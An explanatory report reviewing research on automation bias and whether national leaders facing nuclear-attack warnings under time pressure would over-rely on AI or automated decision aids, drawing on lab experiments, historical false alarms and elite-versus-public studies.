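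When an event is as rare as a nuclear attack, a warning system can be right on almost every night even though most of its warnings are false. Suppose a system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, a real attack comes on one night in 100,000, and the system detects every real attack. It would be right on 99.9% of nights. But in 100,000 nights it would produce about 100 false warnings and one true one, so a given warning would have about a 1% chance of being right. A briefer could truthfully quote either figure as the system's reliability, and a leader who heard only the first would trust the warning far too much.

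These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well because there have been no real attacks to detect. Not knowing how reliable the aid is could therefore lead a leader to rely on it more or less, depending on what the leader assumes.

### Disputed aims and unequal costs

Most of the experiments used tasks with a correct answer. In a crisis, people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how much to risk for an ally or how many civilian deaths they would accept. This should make a leader less willing to adopt a machine's recommendation, because any recommendation depends on a view of what matters. This reluctance offers less protection against over-reliance when the machine reports a fact, such as whether missiles are in the air.

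There is little direct evidence on this, since Salatino and colleagues did not report how often participants agreed with the AI in their moral scenarios.

Experiments also tend to count accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice as equal mistakes, which a leader can't do. In the invented example of 100 questions, where the aid is right on 90, the hurried person who accepted its advice uncritically scored higher than the person with ample time. The next table counts each person's mistakes and shows what happens if accepting wrong advice is more harmful.

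| Pattern | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Total cost if both mistakes cost 1 | Total cost if accepting wrong advice costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample time | 5 | 18 | 23 | 68 |
| Hurry, uncritical acceptance | 9.5 | 4.5 | 14 | 99.5 |
| Hurry, selective checking | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 54.5 |

Uncritical acceptance adds 4.5 cases of accepting wrong advice and removes 13.5 cases of rejecting right advice. These changes cancel out if accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice (13.5 ÷ 4.5). Above that ratio, uncritical acceptance does more harm overall, even though it is more accurate. Rice and colleagues found that hurried people became more accurate with a good aid, but this would be good news for a leader only if the two mistakes did roughly the same harm.

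The relative harm of accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one would vary among the recommendations a leader receives. If a machine reports an attack, accepting a wrong report could start a war, while rejecting a right one could leave the country unprepared. If it reports that there is no attack, the risks are reversed.

High stakes might make people more careful, which would lower reliance. Participants in Strickland's 2021 aircraft experiment faced a heavy penalty for wrongly accepting the aid's advice and used the aid cautiously, but no comparison group faced a smaller penalty. The penalty in Haduong and Smith's experiment mainly slowed people down.

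### Advisers who can check

Almost everyone in these experiments worked alone, while a leader can ask advisers to test a machine's claim. This ought to lower reliance on the machine, but adding a second person may not be enough. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked in the simulated cockpit alone and 48 pairs did so with both members responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students who worked alone.

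Telling students that they must verify every instruction didn't significantly reduce their errors either, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Only explaining how people over-rely on automation helped. Students given that explanation followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training.

The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve and looked at the same screen as the first. Advisers to a head of government are specialists, and some can consult other sources. Suppose each of three advisers has an even chance of spotting a machine's error. If they check separate sources and their chances are independent, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all interpret the same screen in the same way, they'll miss it half the time, as one adviser would.

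### Having to answer for the decision

Leaders have to justify their decisions to parliaments, voters and sometimes inquiries. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested a mild form of accountability with students in the simulated cockpit. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were misled less often by the automation's mistakes than those who did not.

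*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit from accountability. Fifty-two students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if the researchers had made the students accountable.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional airline pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect on their performance. Heads of government may already be used to public scrutiny, so more of it might likewise have little effect on their behaviour.

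Accountability can also push people towards the choice they expect others to approve of. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) cites research in which people made worse decisions because they anticipated a third party's preferences. A leader has a reason to follow the computer if they expect an inquiry into any decision to ignore it, but a reason to override it if they expect to answer for a needless war.

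### The power to postpone

Experiments usually require an answer on every trial, and some count a late answer as wrong. Leaders can often wait, ask for more evidence or take a smaller step. This should lower their reliance on a decision aid, because a leader who is unsure doesn't have to choose between the aid's answer and a guess.

People don't always want to wait. Skitka asked 61 students to imagine supervising a nuclear power plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. Judging by the published averages, they chose to shut the reactor down about two-thirds of the time, whether the computer or the gauges indicated a problem. They leaned more strongly towards a shutdown when wrongly keeping the reactor running could release radiation.

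In a similar scenario about a car with possible engine trouble, 69 students tended to pull over in a safe neighbourhood, even when the less reliable source reported the problem. In a dangerous neighbourhood, they showed no overall preference for stopping. People in these scenarios therefore seemed to favour whichever course looked safer.

A leader warned of an attack may see no safe course. Putting bomber crews on alert is somewhat like shutting down the reactor, since it is costly but reversible, although the other side may notice and respond. Launching missiles isn't reversible. How long the leader can wait depends partly on the country's weapons. A country with missiles on submarines at sea, for example, can still retaliate after losing its missiles on land. The students had no deadline and nothing at stake, so their answers are only a weak guide to how a leader would decide.

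### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

Early-warning systems indicate that an attack may be under way but don't recommend a response. They are more like the display that showed pilots where the ice was than the one that recommended what to do. Officers who receive a warning have to decide whether it is real, and a leader would then have to decide how to respond.

| | November 1979 | September 1983 | January 1995 |
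|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the warning | US command posts | A Soviet duty officer | Russian officers, then the president |
| Cause | A training tape | Sunlight reflected off clouds | A Norwegian research rocket |
| Time to decide | Three to seven minutes for a president, according to Gates | About five minutes, by the officer's account | Under ten minutes, by most accounts |
| What people checked | Radars and satellites | Whether other observers saw a launch, and whether the attack made sense | The rocket's path |
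| Did it reach the leader? | No | Not as far as is known | Yes |

#### 1979: a training tape

On 9 November 1979, a technician mistakenly loaded a tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a computer at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for missiles. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) reports that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an emergency command aircraft took off.

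Officers then checked the early-warning radars and the satellites that detect launches. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, neither showed an attack, and the alert ended. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, so people were sceptical from the start.

Gates's memoirs recount that William Odom, a military assistant, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning and told him that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before calling the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* also says that he was about to call Carter when the warning turned out to be false.

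The accounts are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how long anyone believed the warning. Defence officials said at the time that the alert had not been urgent enough to notify top officials, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). According to an official account, officers recognised the alarm as false in less than six minutes. But the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles.

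#### Other warnings in the same months

American records from 1979 and 1980 describe several less famous cases. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), Brzezinski's military assistant told him about a radar that had indicated "with high confidence" that a missile would land off the coast of Oregon. Under the rules, the duty officer should have brought Brzezinski and the defence secretary into a conference call. The officers considered this but did not do it at once.

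Five months later, a projected missile track covered parts of Alaska, Canada and Oregon. This time the missiles were real, but they were heading for Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union. Odom (1980) says in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that he joined the call within a minute and that it ended after five minutes.

A faulty computer component produced three false warnings in two weeks. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, says the first lasted six seconds and the second about 30 minutes. Engineers changed the program to recognise the fault, but when the fault occurred again, the program did not recognise it immediately.

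During the second of these warnings, the number of missiles on the displays kept changing, seemingly at random, according to PBS. The earlier training tape had shown a realistic attack. An officer could have spotted the random numbers at a glance, much as a cadet with four seconds might spot obviously wrong advice, but needed the radars and satellites to find out that the attack on the tape wasn't real.

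#### 1983: five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he had not been certain.

Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve many more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and other observers had not confirmed a launch. Ground radar could have settled the question, but only once any missiles came into view. So he judged the warning partly by whether it was plausible, which was faster than waiting for more data. That check would have failed if the false warning had shown a realistic attack, as the training tape did.

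#### 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the coast of Norway. It resembled a missile launched from a submarine. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

This warning did reach the leader. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connected him with military commanders, for the first time. Russian officers tracked the rocket and concluded within minutes that it was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that the military ever seriously thought it was an attack, so Yeltsin may have been under less pressure than the story suggests.

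#### What can three cases show?

People had only minutes in each of these cases, and nobody ordered retaliation. The cases show that people in a hurry can resist a frightening machine report, but not how often they would. The three well-known cases are not a representative sample, because each is famous for a false warning that ended safely. There was also no comparison group with more time. The cases from 1979 and 1980 add more warnings but were selected in the same way.

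Subordinates deal with many warnings before a leader hears of them. If they catch most of the errors, the few warnings that reach the leader should be more reliable than warnings in general, and the leader would have good reason to take them more seriously. But it would be a mistake to give that extra weight to a warning that subordinates passed on only because they ran out of time to check it.

### Do leaders already take advice from AI?

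Some heads of government have used AI for ordinary work. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat to get a second opinion. After criticism, his spokesman said Kristersson did not give the chatbots sensitive information. In 2023, Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, presented an AI system called Ion as an honorary adviser that would collect citizens' opinions from the internet.

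AI can also reach a leader indirectly. Britain's Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, developed a tool called Redbox that summarises documents and helps officials draft briefings.

None of these examples involves a leader deciding within minutes whether to follow a machine's recommendation. Kristersson's use is the closest to the two-step experiments if he forms his own view before asking for a second opinion. A leader who receives a briefing written with Redbox, by contrast, may see the AI's summary before forming a view and may not know that a machine helped write it. In that case, the leader can't take the machine's reliability into account and will judge the briefing by how much they trust the official who sent it.

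## Do leaders respond to such tests as other people do?

Serving politicians are at least as prone to some common errors of judgement as other people, and political elites and the public respond in much the same way in most experiments that test both. These findings don't show whether a deadline would make a leader follow a machine's advice more often. The closest experiments on national security tested members of the public, students and policy professionals.

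Leaders could differ from other people in how much they rely on an aid in general, or in how much a deadline changes their reliance. In an invented example, ordinary people give way to an aid in 40% of disagreements when they have ample time and 60% when they are in a hurry. If leaders gave way in 20% and 40%, they would be more sceptical at both speeds, but the deadline would affect them just as much. If they gave way in 40% at both speeds, they would look like everyone else until time ran short, and then the deadline would have no effect on them. To find out, a researcher has to compare two changes:

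difference in response = (leaders in a hurry − leaders with time) − (others in a hurry − others with time)

The difference is 0 points for the sceptical leaders (20 − 20) and −20 points for the leaders whom the deadline doesn't affect (0 − 20). A study that compared leaders with other people at only one speed could not measure it.

### Elites and citizens in the same experiments

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer made this kind of comparison in a 2022 meta-analysis of experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. For each experiment, he tested whether the treatment affected the two groups differently. Guntermann and Lenz report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that only 19 of the 162 differences (11.7%) were statistically significant. Kertzer had adjusted for the number of comparisons,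 because about 8 of the 162 would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the groups never differed. Guntermann and Lenz found that the result held up in many robustness tests.

He also found that elites and citizens held similar views on foreign policy once he allowed for demographic differences between them. In his paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many of the gaps in political attitudes to these differences rather than to expertise.

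This is good evidence that leaders don't routinely respond to experiments in a completely different way from everyone else. It is weaker evidence that they respond identically, because few politicians take part in research and small samples give imprecise results. In a hypothetical experiment with 100 politicians and 2,000 citizens, half of each group gets a tight deadline, and about half of all participants follow the aid. The margin of error on the difference between the deadline's effects on politicians and citizens would be about 20 percentage points. If the deadline made citizens 10 points more likely to follow the aid, the researchers couldn't tell whether it had no effect on politicians or twice the effect.

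Kertzer's result also depends on which experiments researchers had chosen to run. If most changes to a political survey affect elites and citizens alike, a deadline might too. But a deadline limits how much people can take in, and experience could matter more for coping with that limit than for reacting to a change in a question's wording.

Politicians don't seem any better than the public at resisting temptation, either. In five experiments, the political scientist Curtis Bram found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance.

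### Politicians and sunk costs

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as likely as other people to make several common errors of judgement.

One task concerned *sunk costs*, money or effort that people have already spent and can't get back. A sensible decision about whether to continue a project depends only on its future costs and benefits, but people often continue because they have already invested in it. Sheffer and colleagues asked politicians and citizens to vote on whether to extend a small loan programme, and varied the information they received.

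A leader who tends to stick with past decisions may also stick with a first judgement after an aid gives better advice. Hurried participants in Cao's experiment tended to keep their first answers, so a deadline might strengthen the habit. But if the leader's first judgement was based on the aid's advice, the same habit would keep them following the aid. The sunk-cost result therefore doesn't predict whether leaders would rely on an aid more or less than other people.

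It does weaken the argument that high office protects people from ordinary mistakes. Voters and parties may not choose politicians for their resistance to errors of judgement.

### Can students stand in for leaders?

Students are easy to recruit, so researchers can test many of them and randomly assign them different deadlines, which makes it easier to show that the deadline caused a change in behavior. If leaders respond to most experiments much as citizens do, students may be a reasonable place to start.

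Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* makes a broader version of this argument about surveys of the American public, saying that the psychological factors that affect ordinary people also affect presidents. That is probably true, but people with the same basic psychology can respond differently if they have different knowledge and training. For example, the aircrew in Hurault's experiment made far fewer mistakes under the same ten-second limit after 45 minutes of practice.

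The best way to check whether students can stand in for professionals is to give both groups the same experiment. *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World* (Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, 2006) reports such a comparison between military officers and students at a public university. Researchers need to compare how each group responds to a change as well as what it chooses. For example, officers might favour military action more than students do in every condition but react to a deadline in the same way. Officers also differ from heads of government, because they have training that most leaders lack and don't have the final say on whether to go to war.

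A more basic problem with predicting leaders' behaviour from students is that the student results also differ. Rice's hurried participants followed a good aid more often, while Rieger's showed no sign of relying on theirs more. Even if leaders responded exactly as students do, predicting their behaviour would still require knowing which of these experiments resembled the leader's situation.

### Friend or enemy?

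*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; a version appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) reports the experiment whose use of automated advice comes closest to a leader's problem. About 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom looked at pictures of military aircraft and said whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

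Participants first did five practice rounds with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They got 2.65 right on average, barely better than guessing. Then they judged ten more aircraft. In most rounds they received advice after their first answer and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in training, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

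Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often when the adviser was a well-trained human analyst. When the adviser was still in training, they switched more often after advice from the AI than after advice from the human.

#### What the time limit can show

Participants had 10 seconds in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones. In the harder rounds, they were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after advice from the AI, and about 4.1 points more likely after advice from a human.

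In the face-matching experiment, people in a hurry switched more mainly because they made more mistakes, and so disagreed with the aid more often. That can't explain the rise here. Half of the types of advice were wrong, and the researchers assigned them at random. If *p* is a person's chance of being right at first, then:

chance of disagreeing with the advice = p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

So participants probably disagreed with the advice about half the time, in easy and hard rounds alike. If they changed their answers only when they disagreed, they gave way in roughly 46% of disagreements overall. The extra switching in harder rounds means they gave way about 7 percentage points more often when they disagreed with the AI.

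The time limit may not be why participants gave way more in the five harder rounds. These rounds always came after the five easier ones, and they hid the aircraft's features completely instead of partly, so participants may have given way more because they saw less or were getting tired. The rise was similar with a human adviser, which suggests that participants were unsure of their own answers rather than especially trusting of machines under pressure.

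#### Why the public?

Horowitz and Kahn give several reasons for testing the public. They cite Kertzer's work as evidence that the public can often stand in for elites. They also argue that political elites don't yet have decades of experience with AI that would lead them to decide differently.

Their other main reason for sampling the public is that fairly junior military personnel, not White House officials, would identify aircraft. This makes the public a more suitable sample, but it also means we can infer less from the task about a head of government. The researchers suggest that future studies examine elites and people directly involved in national security.

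Their data suggest how much a leader's background might matter. After advice from the AI, women switched about 3.5 percentage points more often than men. Each step up a six-level education scale added about 0.7 points, and age made almost no difference. A highly educated male leader's predicted rate would therefore be close to the average participant's, because his education would raise it and his sex would lower it. These figures come from comparing members of the public, so they don't measure the effect of experience in government.

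### Experience and confidence

A leader's experience could protect them if it helped them recognise bad advice. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, although they may have rejected some good advice too. In the aircraft task, participants who got every practice round right changed their answers about 18% of the time after the AI's advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

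These good performers still switched about 24% of the time when the advice came from a well-trained human analyst, the same rate as everyone else. So doing well in practice made people more resistant to advice from a machine, but not to advice from an expert. A skilled leader may therefore be less resistant to a machine's assessment when an official passes it on, although Horowitz and Kahn did not test this.

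The relevant experience is also hard to get. A prime minister may have spent 30 years in politics without ever judging a missile warning. Political experience could still help, for example if a leader has learned from it to ask what an adviser might have missed. To find out, a researcher would have to compare experienced and inexperienced politicians on the same task.

#### Does experience with AI help?

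Horowitz and Kahn measured how much participants knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and whether they had used it. They predicted that people with a little experience would rely on AI the most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits.

| Measure | Predicted switching at the lowest level | Peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
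| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The results fit the prediction. A leader who has just started using a chatbot might therefore come to rely on AI more before relying on it less. But the experiment compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone as they gained experience. The curve for knowledge is also uncertain at its highest level, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions perfectly.

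The researchers also looked at switches made after advice from an algorithm by people who had done badly in practice. Among those with the least background in AI, about half of the switches corrected a mistake, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% were corrections. This is more encouraging than the fall in switching, because it suggests that knowing about AI helped people choose which advice to take.

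Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people learn more about AI. He thinks AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war will depend more on whether countries believe they could retaliate after an attack. Countries that believe this seem less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. If he is right, a country's weapons may affect both how it uses AI and how much time its leader has to decide.

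#### The trouble with feeling sure

Confidence could harm a leader by making them reject good advice, as highly confident people did in research that Horowitz and Kahn cite. It could also make a leader accept bad advice without checking it, if the advice agreed with what they already thought. The pilots in Mosier's experiment tended to be more confident when they had looked at less information.

The aircraft experiment can't separate confidence from ability, because the researchers measured confidence by practice scores. Someone who got all five practice rounds right had reason to feel confident. A leader who has won elections may feel just as confident without being good at judging missile warnings. To separate the two, researchers could ask people how confident they felt before testing them, or give people of equal ability different feedback on their practice.

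### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation in which participants play a US president responding to a reported nuclear attack. The president has 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before the incoming attack destroys them. Weiner and Kütt ran their research between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and Washington-based policy professionals, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

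*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a virtual-reality simulation that starts with an alarm and a voice telling the president to follow a military officer. The participant then has three options for retaliating. In an interview reproduced in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said that most people chose an escalatory option and very few decided not to respond.

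CISAC's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024), a summary of a talk by Weiner, describes the research as an experiment and two controlled observations. It says the results cast doubt on how far any US president would meet the basic standards of rational decision-making during an attack.

That conclusion goes far beyond students and policy professionals. The choice to retaliate also doesn't show by itself that people relied too much on the warning. Some may have retaliated because they thought the warning was probably right, and others because they doubted it but feared losing the chance to respond.

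In *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) recorded what participants did and interviewed them afterwards, which could help to separate these explanations. They deposited the transcripts in a research archive, with release due in December 2025. Researchers could use them to count how many people asked whether the warning might be false, and to see what those people then chose.

The simulation resembles a leader's situation much more closely than the aircraft task does. But the published summaries describe only one time limit, so the results can't show what people would have done with an hour. The summaries also don't mention any automated recommendation about how to respond.

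#### Who writes the list?

The three options may have influenced people as much as the clock did. In a survey experiment that Scientific American describes, Weiner found that more people chose not to launch when the list included that option than when it offered only nuclear strikes. Those who switched to not launching had mostly been choosing the strike with the fewest deaths.

Adding a deadlier strike to the options can make people more likely to choose the less deadly one. Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues asked people to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save American troops. In earlier versions, participants decided whether to approve a single strike, which would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranians. When the researchers offered both strikes and the option of not striking, more people chose the strike that would kill 100,000. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*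 (2026) also describes how an otherwise unacceptable option can look attractive next to another one.

An automated planning aid could influence a leader in the same way even if the leader rejected its top recommendation. Suppose the aid ranks three possible strikes but doesn't list waiting as an option. A leader who rejects the top-ranked strike and chooses the mildest one has still relied on the aid to decide which options were possible. A researcher who counted only how often leaders followed the top recommendation would miss this reliance.

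Weiner wants presidents' advisers to present the option of not launching as prominently as the others. The same rule would be easy to apply to software. But these surveys did not compare deadlines, so they can't show whether people in a hurry depend on the list of options more than people with time to think of their own.

### Testing leaders directly

Politicians and officials sometimes take part in experiments about nuclear war. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes a survey of UK members of parliament and US and UK government employees. Respondents were more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country without them if the public supported it.

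Some serving American politicians have also tried Weiner and Kütt's simulation. IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill* reports that representatives of both parties and more than 30 senior congressional staff took part in January 2022. The event was a demonstration, so it wasn't designed to measure the effect of a deadline.

| Study | Participants | Automated recommendation | Deadline |
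|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | The public in nine countries | Yes, compared with human advice | 10 or 7 seconds, but the images changed too |
| Weiner and Kütt | Students and policy professionals | None described | 15 minutes, with no comparison described |
| Peace Research Center Prague | UK parliamentarians, US and UK government employees | None described | None described |

None of these studies varied the deadline for serving leaders, with or without automated advice.

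To compare politicians with other people, researchers could add a machine's assessment to a simulation like Weiner and Kütt's. They would give some politicians 5 minutes and others 15, make the assessment wrong in some cases, and run the same test on members of the public. They would also need to record whether participants questioned the assessment.

Finding enough politicians would be difficult. In the invented experiment with 100 politicians and 2,000 citizens, cutting the margin of error from 20 points to about 11 would take 400 politicians. Researchers could use fewer if each person judged several cases at both time limits, but the politicians would then be practising a decision that a real leader might face only once.
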